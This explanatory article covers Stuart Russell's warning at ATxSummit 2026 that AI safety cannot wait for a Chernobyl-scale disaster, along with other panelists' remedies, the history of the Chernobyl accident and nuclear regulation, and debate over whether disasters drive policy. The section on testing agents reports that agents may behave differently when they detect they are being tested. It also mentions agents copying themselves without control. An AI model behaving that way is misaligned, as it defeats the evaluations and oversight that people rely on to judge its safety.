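# The ATxSummit warning that AI safety cannot wait for a "Chernobyl moment"

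## What the speakers said at ATxSummit in May 2026

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through misuse, failure or loss of human control. Much of the argument in the field is about how much governments should demand of AI companies before a disaster happens. Five speakers discussed this on 21 May 2026 on a panel at ATxSummit, a technology conference in Singapore. One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, compared a possible AI disaster with the 1986 accident at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine, and urged his listeners to act before one happens. A headline about the panel later used the phrase "Chernobyl moment", which means an accident bad enough to turn the public against a whole technology.

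### The panel and the record of it

ATxSummit ran on 20 and 21 May at the Capella hotel on Sentosa, Singapore. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency that develops and regulates Singapore's digital and media industries, organised it. The summit is part of a larger event, Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG), and its plenary sessions were by invitation only. The organisers expected more than 4,000 participants from over 50 countries, according to Digital Watch's *ATxSummit 2026 to focus on AI governance and digital growth in Asia*. The journalist Grace Chng remembered the summit two years earlier as a conference about digital transformation and sustainable growth. In *Governance, trust and the rise of agentic AI*, Chng (2026) wrote that this one kept returning to accountability, especially for AI systems that act on their own.

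The panel had the title "Building AI's Guardrails: A House of Trust". The programme in ATxSG's *Video On Demand* puts it on Thursday 21 May, the second day, from 11:00 to 11:55 in the morning. Denise Wong, an assistant chief executive of IMDA, moderated. Her five speakers, with the posts that ATxSG's *Building AI’s Guardrails* gives them, came from quite different places:

- Stuart Russell is Distinguished Professor of Computer Science at the University of California, Berkeley. He has studied AI for more than 40 years, co-wrote one of its standard textbooks and founded a safety research centre at Berkeley in 2016, as Fortune (2026) recounts.
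- Karan Bhatia is Google's global head of government affairs and public policy. Before joining the company in 2018 he held senior posts in the US government, the last of them as Deputy US Trade Representative, according to his biography at the World Governments Summit.
- Elham Tabassi directs the AI and Emerging Tech Initiative at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington.
- Ya-Qin Zhang is Chair Professor of AI Science at Tsinghua University in Beijing and founding dean of its Institute for AI Industry Research.
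- Rebecca Finlay is chief executive of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that Responsible AI UK describes as a community of over 100 partners in 17 countries.

Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reported in early June that Russell and Zhang had both signed a declaration at a London meeting on AI-enabled attacks. They already had common ground, so their agreement on stage probably shouldn't count as two independent opinions.

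All the quotations from the panel come from one trade-press report, Computer Weekly's *AI safety cannot wait for a ‘Chernobyl moment’, experts warn*. ATxSG lists the session among its videos, so a recording presumably exists, but the listing has no transcript and the other coverage of the summit does not confirm the wording. The individual quotations are specific and fit what the speakers have argued elsewhere. The links between them are less certain because Computer Weekly leaves out the moderator's questions and the order of the exchanges. The reporter may have supplied the link when the article says that one speaker "agreed" with another, or that Bhatia "echoed" Russell's urgency.

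Only Russell mentions Chernobyl in the article, although the headline attributes the warning to "experts". He mentions it once to make his argument and once to close it ("Don't wait for Chernobyl"). Bhatia's remark, supposedly an echo of Russell's, is about the speed of the technology and doesn't mention a disaster. All five speakers wanted some kind of safeguards, but there is no evidence that the other four shared Russell's view of what a disaster would do to the industry.

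### Russell's argument

Russell made his case in a few sentences. Put in order, it goes like this:

1. Suppose an AI system causes a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl.
2. Regulators will respond, but so will society at large, and people will say "shut it down".
3. The trillions of dollars going into AI will then have bought nothing.
4. Anyone who wants the benefits of AI therefore has to secure its safety first, because "without safety, there are no benefits".

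Russell rejects the common industry view that safety is something to trade against speed or profit. He argues that even an investor who cared only about the return on a data centre, and not about the victims of an AI accident, would have a reason to prevent one.

The Chernobyl argument also rests on a weaker assumption than Russell's better-known warnings. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February, he said technology executives were in an "arms race", and Fortune summarised his worst case as the extinction of the human race. Many people reject that possibility outright. The Chernobyl argument depends only on an accident that society survives and is angry about, and plenty of people who think extinction far-fetched would grant that one could happen.

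Because its claim is this modest, the argument now depends on a prediction about public behaviour. The move from the second step to the third rests on an unstated premise, that the demand to shut AI down would succeed. For it to succeed, the public would have to be angry at AI in general and not just at the company at fault, and the anger would have to last in enough countries to strand the investment. Russell's evidence that this can happen is Chernobyl, a single case from an industry that differs from AI in many ways. For example, a reactor is a large building in a known place, while a model is a file that anyone who has it can copy.

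A second gap is that Computer Weekly quotes no probability from Russell, although how much anyone should spend on preventing the disaster depends on how likely it is. In a column for The New World, Tanit Koch gives a version of his reasoning with numbers. In that version, society accepts a risk of nuclear meltdown of about one in a million a year. For human extinction it might accept one in 100 million, roughly the risk from an asteroid. Some AI chief executives put the risk from their own technology nearer one in ten, which is ten million times the acceptable level. They have no way to measure that risk, so their figure is a guess and the ratio deserves little weight. Still, if they overestimate the risk by a factor of a thousand, it is ten thousand times too high.

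In November, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) also attributed the Chernobyl comparison to Geoffrey Hinton, another prominent AI researcher. Its headline predicts a disaster, whereas Russell, at least in Singapore, said only what would follow if one happened.

### Models, agents and the trouble with testing them

Much of the rest of the discussion was about whether anyone can tell if an AI system is safe. An AI model is a program made by training a neural network on a very large amount of data. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, take in text and produce text. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

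An AI agent is a system that plans and takes actions with tools or accounts, often over many steps, instead of only answering a prompt. If a user asks a chatbot about a dental appointment, it will suggest what to write to the dentist. An agent with access to the user's calendar and email can book the appointment, but it can also make a mistake and book the wrong one. Most current agents use a language model, and they differ from chatbots in having this kind of access.

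In pre-release testing, a developer or an outside tester examines a model or agent before the public or customers can use it. Testers often use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, such as exam questions or programming problems, to score and compare different systems.

Tabassi called the evidence from such tests "thin". She said benchmarks do not always predict how a system will behave in real use, and agents make the problem worse. A tester can usually compare a language model's inputs with its outputs, but an agent changes its surroundings as it works, so the tenth step of a task may depend on what the first nine did to a database or a website. She added that agents may behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. It can undermine testing, which is only useful if systems behave similarly outside the test.

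Zhang also said that an agent can carry out thousands of steps on its own over 20 or 30 hours, while most existing evaluation tools were built when the field focused on pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training a model. As an illustration of why length matters, an agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, would finish 1,000 steps without a mistake about 37% of the time, and 3,000 steps about 5% of the time. Real agents notice and repair some of their errors, so these figures are too pessimistic as a forecast, but they show how a system can look nearly perfect in short tests and still go wrong regularly in long jobs.

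Other work from 2026 supports the two speakers' general point. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that systematic evaluations of agents' reliability are few and lack common standards, and warned that some faults may appear only in real use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise called safety practices around agents immature. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined what the developers of 30 agents had made public. It found no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. The index measures only disclosure, so developers may have run tests they didn't publish. But unpublished tests may not much help a customer or regulator decide whether to trust an agent.

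### Five speakers, several remedies

The panelists differed on what to do, though more in emphasis than in open dispute. Russell wanted AI to follow the principle that governs medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants, with "the onus on the developer" to show that a system is safe enough. Those industries usually apply the principle through licensing, which bars a company from building or selling a product until an authority has accepted its evidence. Computer Weekly doesn't quote Russell explicitly asking for a licensing authority, but it's hard to see how developers could bear the onus if nobody had the power to turn them down.

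Zhang pointed to the same three industries but proposed different steps: labels on AI-generated content, a register of AI agents, and measures to prevent agents from copying themselves without control. He thought governments could take these steps immediately. They perhaps look quicker because none of them requires a developer to prove anything about safety in advance.

Tabassi argued that governance has to cover design, development, deployment and monitoring, and that a certificate issued once is not enough. She wanted monitoring and incident reports, which are structured accounts of harms and near misses, to keep providing evidence after release. Finlay agreed that pre-release testing is necessary but not sufficient. She worried that companies' incident reports and environmental disclosures follow no common standard, so nobody can compare them. She also said that how closely a company watches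 an agent should depend on what is at stake in the task, whether anyone can reverse the agent's actions, and what access the agent has. She advised companies to start with low-risk pilots and only later use several agents on high-risk work.

Tabassi's and Finlay's proposals suit harms that are frequent and limited, because a company can learn from early cases and prevent later ones. They fit Russell's scenario less well, because if the first serious failure is itself the disaster, monitoring will record it too late to prevent it. Near misses might give warning if they occur and people report them.

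Bhatia's position differed most from Russell's. He said the technology moves "far too fast for traditional methods of governance" and asked for constant contact between regulators and industry to share intelligence about threats and keep revising the options for regulation. He also warned that if countries adopt very different rules, companies may move their activity to the more lenient ones. He favoured international convergence on shared standards, but expected each country to strike its own balance as it competes for investment.

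Google would be subject to any strict rules and could easily move its activity, so Bhatia had an interest in both claims. They may still be right, and regulators do struggle to write technical rules that are still relevant two years later. But speed is a weaker objection to Russell's proposal than it first appears. If the developer bears the burden of proof, the regulator doesn't have to keep up with the technology, because the product can't be released until the evidence is good enough. The objection then becomes about what is lost by waiting. Elsewhere at the summit, according to Tabla's *ATX Summit 2026* (2026), Bhatia raised the risk of misuse alongside that of "missed use", in which poorer countries go without the technology's benefits.

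### What the host wanted

Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, gave two speeches that week that explain why Singapore wanted to hold this conversation. The first, on 18 May, opened the main conference of the International Scientific Exchange for AI Safety. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, Teo (2026) said that Singapore wants to be a leading AI hub but cannot outspend its rivals, so it will compete on trust. She presented safety as part of the country's "value proposition" rather than a brake on innovation, since hospitals, banks and public agencies will build AI into important systems only if they have confidence in it. She raised concerns about fraud and fake content, cyberattacks, jobs, dependence on a few foreign companies and, more briefly, a loss of control over AI. She asked companies to be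 responsible and transparent, and announced a scheme to accredit independent AI testers, which the AI Verify Foundation calls the first of its kind in Asia.

Two days later, Teo opened ATxSummit itself. *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at ATxSummit 2026* (Teo, 2026) was mostly about adoption, with national "missions" in four sectors that make up over 40% of the economy: connectivity, advanced manufacturing, healthcare and finance. She said the missions depend on governance and partnerships with industry. She also said that international rules would take time, and that Singapore was meanwhile setting expectations and adjusting them as it went, for instance by updating its framework for AI agents that day. She mentioned that Russell and Zhang were among the researchers who had just revised the Singapore Consensus.

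The partnerships were announced on the same day. OpenAI committed more than S$300 million (about US$234 million, as converted in Tolomia, 2026) and will open its first Applied AI Lab outside the United States, with a planned staff of over 200, according to Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI). The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits $300m to boost AI skills* noted that the agreement gave no timeframe for the money. NVIDIA announced a research lab. Google signed a National AI Partnership with the government covering health, education and the testing of agents, as described in MDDI's *Google and Singapore Expand Partnership to Accelerate AI Impact* (2026). Bhatia, Google's head of government affairs, sat on IMDA's panel the next morning.

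This shows which remedies the host preferred, though it doesn't discredit the discussion. IMDA's *Singapore deepens AI ecosystem with global collaborators to accelerate real-world deployment* (2026) contrasts "a top-down regulatory approach" with the agency's preference for writing frameworks together with industry. That preference is close to what Bhatia asked for, but not to what Russell asked for. US Under Secretary Jacob Helberg had also been on stage an hour before the panel, and GovInsider's *Greater collaboration required to realise the full potential of technology* (2026) describes the American strategy as led by the private sector.

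The mood outside the hotel was less friendly to AI. Meta had dismissed 8,000 staff, 100 of them in Singapore, a few hours before the summit opened. Siew (2026), in *ATxSummit*, expected Singapore's leaders to find it "increasingly tough to sell AI as a force for good". If he is right, the public hostility that Russell predicted might begin without an accident, and if an accident did happen, people would already be losing patience with AI.

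Teo and Russell both held that safety and the benefits of AI go together, but for different reasons. Teo argued that safety produces confidence, which brings adoption and investment. Russell argued that safety prevents the event that would end the investment. A testing scheme that reassured customers without making systems any safer would serve Teo's aim for a while but work against Russell's, because more hospitals and banks would be relying on the system when it failed.

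## The Chernobyl accident and what it did to nuclear power

Russell's warning depends on what happened to nuclear power after 26 April 1986, when a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power station. Public fear and anger followed, and some countries turned against the technology, but most of the world's reactors kept running. In the United States, which had the most reactors, companies had stopped ordering new ones eight years before the accident.

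### How the reactor exploded

A nuclear reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. Each split releases neutrons, which split more atoms. Operators control the rate with rods that absorb neutrons. Pushing the rods into the core slows the reaction, and pulling them out speeds it up. Chernobyl's four reactors were RBMKs, a type the Soviet Union built only on its own territory, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl*. In an RBMK, water flows up through the core and boils, and the steam drives turbines.

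The reactor design had two serious faults. First, steam could speed up the reaction. Steam absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, so in some conditions a rise in power boiled more water, and the extra steam raised the power again. Second, each control rod had a length of graphite, which absorbs very few neutrons, below the part that absorbed them. When a fully raised rod started to come down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core and sped up the reaction there. An emergency shutdown, which sends in all the rods at once, could therefore begin by raising the power. The rods also took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

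The fullest official account is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), which specialists call INSAG-7. An advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, wrote it to correct a 1986 report that had relied heavily on what Soviet scientists told the group.

The accident happened during a safety test. The staff wanted to know how long a turbine, slowing down after a power cut, could keep the main cooling pumps going. They had tried this the year before, but the power ran down too quickly, as the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986* explains. The second attempt went roughly like this:

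1. At 14:00 on 25 April the operators switched off the emergency cooling system, as the test procedure required. The reactor then ran at half power for about 11 hours, which was not part of the plan.
2. At 00:28 on 26 April, during a change from one control system to another, the power fell to 30 megawatts of heat. The test called for 700. The operators could get back only to 200, because xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, had built up in the core. They had pulled almost all the rods out to compensate.
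3. They went ahead anyway. All eight main pumps were running, and the water entering the core was so close to boiling that a small disturbance could turn much of it into steam.
4. Shortly after 01:23 they cut off the steam to the turbine. The four pumps it powered slowed down, more water boiled, and the power began to rise.
5. The emergency shutdown sent in the rods, which probably sped up the reaction in the lower half of the core. Within seconds fuel channels burst and the pressure lifted the reactor's 2,000-tonne cover.

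The advisory group was not certain what set off the final surge. It called the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor" and added that a pump failure or a broken fuel channel could have caused much the same accident.

The 1986 report mostly blamed operators who disabled safety systems and broke rules. INSAG-7 retracts much of this. The chief engineer could authorize turning off the emergency cooling, and its absence probably made no difference. Procedures required the operators to block one of the automatic shutdowns at low power. No rule prohibited running below 700 megawatts, although there should have been one. The operators did break the rule setting a minimum for the rods' remaining control over the reaction, but the computer that calculated this figure was 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to update it. Nobody had told them that the figure mattered for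 preventing a runaway reaction. The group still thought the operators had acted badly, above all in changing the test on the spot when the reactor was not in the state the plan assumed.

Staff at the Ignalina station in Lithuania had discovered the fault in the control rods in 1983, three years before the accident. The chief design engineer told the other RBMK stations that he would correct it, but he never did. An accident at a Leningrad reactor in 1975 had also exposed weaknesses in the design, but Chernobyl's operators never learned what had caused it. The IAEA group concluded that an independent safety review would surely have found the faults, and that the Soviet regulator was too weak to resist pressure for production.

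The secrecy continued after the explosion. The government waited 36 hours to tell local residents, and admitted the accident publicly on 28 April, after Swedish instruments had detected the radiation (Makarin, Qian and Wang, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, 2024). At the IAEA's review meeting in Vienna that August, the Soviet delegation left out the fault in the rods. Western nuclear spokesmen had their own reasons to accept a story about human error, since they were trying to convince the public that such an accident could not happen in their own countries (*Nuclear Engineering International*).

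### Deaths and displacement

Two workers died on the night of the accident, and 28 people died of radiation sickness in the following months. Several thousand people who were children at the time later developed thyroid cancer because of the radiation. Most recovered, but about 15 had died by 2005.

Estimates of the eventual death toll vary widely. Laka (2011), a Dutch documentation centre critical of nuclear power, contrasts the usual official figure of 4,000 cancer deaths with the more than 9,000 it finds in the underlying IAEA and World Health Organization reports, and with a 2009 publication's estimate of up to 900,000. Nobody can count these deaths directly, because doctors cannot distinguish them from other cancer deaths. If five million people each run an extra one-in-a-thousand risk of fatal cancer, about 5,000 of them will die from it, but roughly a million of the five million will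 die of cancer anyway. Researchers therefore multiply estimated doses by a risk per unit of dose, and the result depends on whom they include and whether they think very small doses do any harm.

The estimate of 4,000 deaths covers the roughly 600,000 people with the highest exposure, and the estimate of 9,000 also includes millions of people in less contaminated areas. The 2009 publication used Russian and Ukrainian reports that the official studies had left out, and it counted many causes of death besides cancer. Its total is hard to trust because death rates in the region rose for other reasons as the Soviet Union collapsed. A toll between several thousand and a few tens of thousands seems most likely.

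The authorities relocated about 116,000 people in 1986 and more than 200,000 in later years, and the total is usually given as 330,000 to 350,000. The United Nations figure of 3.5 million, which GZERO Media (2026) repeats, counts people affected, a much broader category. The clean-up took more than 500,000 workers and cost about $68 billion, and in 1991 Belarus was still spending 22% of its national budget on the consequences, according to Makarin and colleagues.

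### Did society shut nuclear power down?

The public reaction Russell described did occur. In Finland, one of the few countries with polls from the time, the share of people with a positive view of nuclear energy fell from 35% to 22%, and the share with a negative view rose from 32% to 44%. The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown* describes how tens of thousands of people joined demonstrations in Kyiv in 1989, and how Ukraine's parliament declared a five-year moratorium on new plants the next year. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and Italy closed its last reactors in 1990.

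Few countries went as far as Italy. Ukraine dropped its moratorium in 1993, when it was short of electricity. The three undamaged reactors at Chernobyl returned to service, and the last ran until December 2000. Britain approved a new reactor, Sizewell B, less than a year after the accident. France had 43 reactors in 1985 and nearly 60 by the end of the century. The number of reactors worldwide rose from 363 in 1985 to a peak of 438 in 2002, and 404 were operating at the start of 2026, according to World Nuclear Industry Status Report figures cited by RenewEconomy. Most of the money already invested in nuclear plants was not wasted, but in many countries nuclear power stopped growing.

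Makarin and colleagues tried to measure how much of that Chernobyl caused. For the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear power plant, they compared the number of reactors each added per year, net of closures, before and after the accident. They also looked separately at the 15 countries that were well-established democracies in 1985, which had 294 of the 363 reactors. The table gives the estimated change after Chernobyl, in reactors per country per year.

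| Countries | No further controls | Allowing for income per person | Allowing for each country's own trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 | −0.30 | −0.68 | −0.61 |
| 15 democracies | −0.70 | −1.19 | −1.01 |
| 19 others | +0.01 (not significant) | −0.28 | −0.30 |

The slowdown is real and was much larger in democracies, as one would expect if angry voters caused it. But I would not attribute these numbers to Chernobyl alone. Every country heard about the accident at the same time, so the study has no unaffected group for comparison, and its estimate includes the effects of anything else that changed in the mid-1980s. The study also counts reactors in operation. Reactors take many years to build, so one that started up in 1988 usually reflected a decision made in the 1970s. An earlier version of the work, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, attributes the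 fall to longer construction delays in democracies. Such delays can explain why half-built reactors opened late, but not why others were never ordered.

That problem is worst for the United States, which had 90 reactors in 1985. The decline there is usually blamed on an earlier accident, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, argue that even this accident came too late to explain most of the decline. Utilities placed their last order in 1978 and eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. About 40% of all the cancellations came before Three Mile Island, a figure repeated in Hultman and Koomey (2013).

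The main reasons were economic. American electricity demand grew by about 7% a year until the early 1970s, but by only around 3% after the oil shocks. Utilities like to have 15 to 20% more capacity than peak demand requires, but from 1975 to 1984 they had 30 to 41% more. Interest rates reached about 20% around 1980, which was ruinous for anyone borrowing to build a plant that would earn nothing for a decade. Koomey and Hultman accept that new rules after Three Mile Island raised costs and that the accident damaged trust in the industry, and they doubt that anyone can divide the blame precisely. Still, when Chernobyl happened in 1986, American utilities had very little future construction left to cancel.

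Where the accident did matter, it gave opponents of nuclear power an opportunity. Makarin and colleagues found that donations from fossil fuel companies to members of the US Congress were correlated with anti-nuclear votes after Chernobyl but not before. In Britain, members of parliament whose campaigns were sponsored by mining unions made more speeches against nuclear energy after the accident, but not more speeches about health in general. These are correlations, but they suggest that public fear had more effect when an organised rival could use it.

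Fear of nuclear power has also weakened with time and need. *40 years after Chernobyl, Iran War pushes world toward nuclear again* (Isachenkov, 2026) reported renewed interest in nuclear power. Construction began on 11 reactors in 2025, more than in all but two of the last 40 years, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025*. Nine of the 11 are in China.

Russell is right about the anger and partly right about its effect on new investment, but mostly wrong if he means that a whole industry shut down. Chernobyl did the most damage to nuclear power where its cost was already hard to justify or where voters could easily reject it.

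### The rules that followed

The quickest improvements were to the reactors themselves. Soviet engineers made the emergency shutdown faster, added material to absorb neutrons and changed the fuel so that steam had less effect on the reaction. Operators now needed two keys to bypass the emergency protection. People had already seen before 1986 that some of these changes were necessary.

Governments also moved quickly to address secrecy. In September 1986, five months after the accident, they adopted two conventions at the IAEA on what countries should do once an accident has happened. The Convention on Early Notification requires a country to tell others about an accident that could send radiation across a border, and the Convention on Assistance sets out how countries ask for and provide help.

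An agreement on preventing accidents took much longer. Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, and it came into force in 1996. It requires each country to have a regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power. The Soviet Union had lacked such a regulator. Every three years governments report on their own nuclear safety and question each other about the reports. The convention has no inspectors and no penalties, so a government that ignores criticism risks little more than embarrassment.

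In the United States, the companies that run reactors set up a stricter system. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, nine months after Three Mile Island, because they had realised that one badly run plant could ruin them all. INPO sends teams that include experienced staff from other companies to inspect each plant about every two years. The teams watch people work, compare what they see with the best practice elsewhere and grade the plant. The chief executives of the other companies see the grades, which are not public.

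Insurance adds financial pressure. American nuclear operators insure their property through a mutual company they own together, which requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. Owners of poorly run plants therefore pay more, and the fellow operators who charge them would have to share the bill for an accident. INPO can also take its concerns to a manager's superiors. After the regulator shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty, INPO's criticism of the owner helped push out its top executives.

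Chernobyl led operators elsewhere to copy part of this system. In 1989 they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow, and companies from both sides of the Cold War joined. Like INPO, WANO organises peer inspections, but its members have no common insurer, and not every country has a strong regulator to step in when an operator refuses to improve. INPO probably works as well as it does because the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a plant.

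Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, proposes something similar for AI: a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, that would cover a few leading developers against catastrophes. It could monitor the developers, charge riskier ones more and refuse cover to those that ignored its standards. Trout works for an AI insurance company, so he has an interest in the idea, but he doesn't claim that the market will produce such an insurer without a legal mandate. The amount private insurers can cover is also limited. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) points out that the state often has to back them for nuclear accidents, and a very large AI accident would presumably raise the same problem.

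### Did the reaction kill more people than the accident?

A rival lesson from Chernobyl is that the world should have been less frightened of nuclear power. Nuclear plants produce almost no air pollution, while coal plants produce a great deal, so if fear of another Chernobyl kept coal plants open, that fear also caused deaths.

Makarin and colleagues estimate the loss at 318 million years of life worldwide. They take their lowest estimate for all countries, 0.301 fewer reactors per country each year, and multiply it by 34 countries and 38 years to get 389 fewer reactors. They then use satellite data on air quality near nuclear plants to estimate that each additional plant saves about 816,000 years of life, and multiply that figure by 389.

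The authors warn against taking the result literally, with good reason. It assumes that growth would otherwise have continued at its earlier pace for almost four decades. The pollution data begin only in 2001. The authors apply an estimate of life-years saved per power plant to a count of reactors, although many plants have several reactors. They also attribute 141 million of the lost life-years to 173 American reactors that were never built, although American utilities had stopped ordering reactors before the accident.

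Even so, the conclusion would hold if the study's estimate were 100 times too high. If Chernobyl eventually kills 9,000 people and each loses 20 years, the total is 180,000 years of life, while one hundredth of the estimate is more than 3 million. The comparison leaves out any meltdowns at the reactors that were never built, which the authors couldn't estimate, but these would have had to be numerous or very severe to reverse the result. The slowdown also harmed safety. With fewer new reactors, democracies kept old ones running, and the average age of their reactors rose by almost four years relative to other countries.

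Germany provides better-documented evidence for the same conclusion. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, it closed half its nuclear plants, fossil fuels replaced the lost power, and air pollution rose. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, cited by Makarin and colleagues, estimate that the closures cost society three to eight billion euros a year.

I think this strengthens Russell's case more than it weakens it. If people overreact to disasters, preventing one avoids the harm from the overreaction as well as the direct harm. It does count against safety rules so expensive that nobody builds anything, since those also leave the coal plants running. But one of the industry's main complaints is that regulators change requirements while a plant is under construction, which is a reason to settle the rules early.

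### Where the comparison with AI holds

Researchers have often compared AI with nuclear technology, but seldom as Russell does. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to give advice about AI. The works fall into four groups: the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions, and safety regulation within countries. None of these groups is about a public backlash that destroys an industry. Only the last, which is fairly new, deals mainly with the kind of safety problem that Chernobyl represents. The others are mostly about weapons and competition between great powers.

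The works Hatz reviewed list many differences between AI and nuclear technology. AI is software, which is harder to detect and monitor than uranium. It develops faster, private companies lead it, and people don't agree about its dangers as they did about nuclear dangers after the bombing of Hiroshima. Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without a close match, because it can supply concepts, show which policies failed and should be avoided, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. That seems right for those purposes, but Russell uses Chernobyl to predict what the public will do, which requires the two cases to be alike in the ways that matter.

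The nuclear and AI industries are alike in at least one way, since companies in each share a reputation. Hinderstein (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that people have come to associate nuclear accidents since Chernobyl with corruption, a lack of transparency and decisions made by too few people. Customers who can't judge an AI model's safety may be just as quick to blame the whole industry for one company's failure. Trout expects an "AI Three Mile Island" to do this kind of collective harm, and thinks each developer has too little reason to prevent it because the others would suffer part of the damage.

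The causes of the accident may apply to AI better than its consequences do. At Chernobyl, the designers knew about a dangerous fault, the operators didn't, and no independent body had the power to insist on a repair. An AI developer could similarly discover a fault in testing, judge that the conditions that trigger it would never arise, and not tell its customers.

The consequences for nuclear power depended more on features that AI lacks. A country that gave up nuclear power could keep its electricity supply by burning coal or gas. People would notice more if a hospital or bank gave up an AI system it relied on, so they might be less willing to accept it. Reactors are also unusually easy to stop, because each one takes years to build in a place where people can protest, and opponents can delay it until the money runs out. Data centres share some of this weakness, but models already in circulation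 do not. American nuclear power was in trouble before either accident because demand had slowed, whereas Russell is warning an industry that is still attracting trillions of dollars.

AI also lacks an equivalent of fallout. Instruments in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away, detected Chernobyl's fallout within two days, so the Soviet government could not keep the accident secret. If an AI company had a serious near miss on its own computers, outsiders would probably learn of it only if someone at the company told them.

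## The argument that only a disaster will make governments act

Months before the Singapore panel, Russell was already telling interviewers about a Chernobyl-scale AI disaster. He got the idea from the head of an AI company, who thought it would take such a disaster to make governments regulate the industry.

### The unnamed chief executive

The fullest version of this argument comes from a late 2025 interview, Whitworth's *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025). Russell said a chief executive, whom he would not name, had described to him an arms race that no company could leave, because its rivals would replace it. The executive thought only governments could stop the race, and he didn't expect them to do so "unless there's a Chernobyl-scale disaster". According to Russell, the executive saw such a disaster as "the best we can hope for", since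 without regulation a much bigger one would follow.

Russell repeated the remark in New Delhi in February 2026, according to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*. He added that nearly all the leading chief executives privately wished they could stop, and that only Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said so publicly. Russell told the story again in a podcast that Gardels quotes in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*. In that version, the executive feared a later catastrophe that might be "irreversible".

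The three accounts agree in substance, but they all come from Russell and so count as one source. Because the original speaker is anonymous, nobody can ask him what he meant or how serious he was. NDTV opens its article by attributing to Russell himself the view that only a disaster could jolt world leaders into action, although in the quotation he is reporting someone else's opinion.

"Chernobyl-scale" is a loose term. The examples Russell gave Whitworth were an attack on financial markets that causes a global recession, cyberattacks that bring down communications, a war or civil conflict started by manipulating opinion, and a small engineered pandemic. He put the deaths at thousands or millions and the cost at several hundred billion dollars or more. Even the low end of that range is several times the cost of the Chernobyl clean-up.

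The remark is convenient for the executive who made it, because if only governments can stop the race and only a disaster can make them act, he has no reason to run his company differently. He may still have been sincere. Russell believes the chief executives of the main AI companies all want to "disarm" but cannot do it alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them, Bove (2026) reported from New Delhi in *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*. By September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were openly calling for a slowdown, according to Martindale (2026) in *AI leaders clash over safety fears*. The executive's pessimism about governments now looks less justified, since several of them acted on AI in 2026 without a disaster.

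In Singapore, Russell predicted a shutdown instead. The two accounts are compatible, because a country could pass new rules and also turn against the technology. But an AI company that survived the disaster would get the regulation it privately wanted if the executive was right, and would lose its investment if Russell was right.

### What a warning shot might do

AI researchers call this kind of event a warning shot, meaning a disaster or near miss that society survives and that is serious enough to alert people to a larger danger. The executive predicted that it would bring good rules, while Russell, in Singapore, predicted a blanket backlash. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would change little, because the companies and countries in the race would still have the same reasons to continue.

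After Chernobyl, reactor safety improved, Italy gave up nuclear power, and France kept building reactors. So the useful question is what makes one result more likely than another.

Political scientists have studied how governments respond to other kinds of disaster. John Kingdon (1984), in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, argued that big policy changes tend to happen when people are paying attention to a problem, somebody already has a workable proposal, and the politics of the moment favour it. A disaster reliably brings only the attention, which fades. Thomas Birkland (1997), in *After Disaster*, compared how the US Congress reacted to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. An organised community of scientists and engineers used each earthquake to press for prevention. No comparable group existed for hurricanes, and Congress talked mostly about relief.

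The *Exxon Valdez* disaster led to a law. The tanker ran aground in Alaska in March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Congress had been arguing about liability for oil spills since the 1970s, so it had proposals ready. It passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months after the spill, raising shipowners' liability and phasing out single-hull tankers.

Congress did not extend background checks on gun buyers after the Sandy Hook shooting. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at a school in Connecticut. A proposal to extend the checks was ready, and polls showed that a large majority of Americans supported it. Four months later it got 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed. The country was paying attention, but well-organised opponents had enough votes to block the bill.

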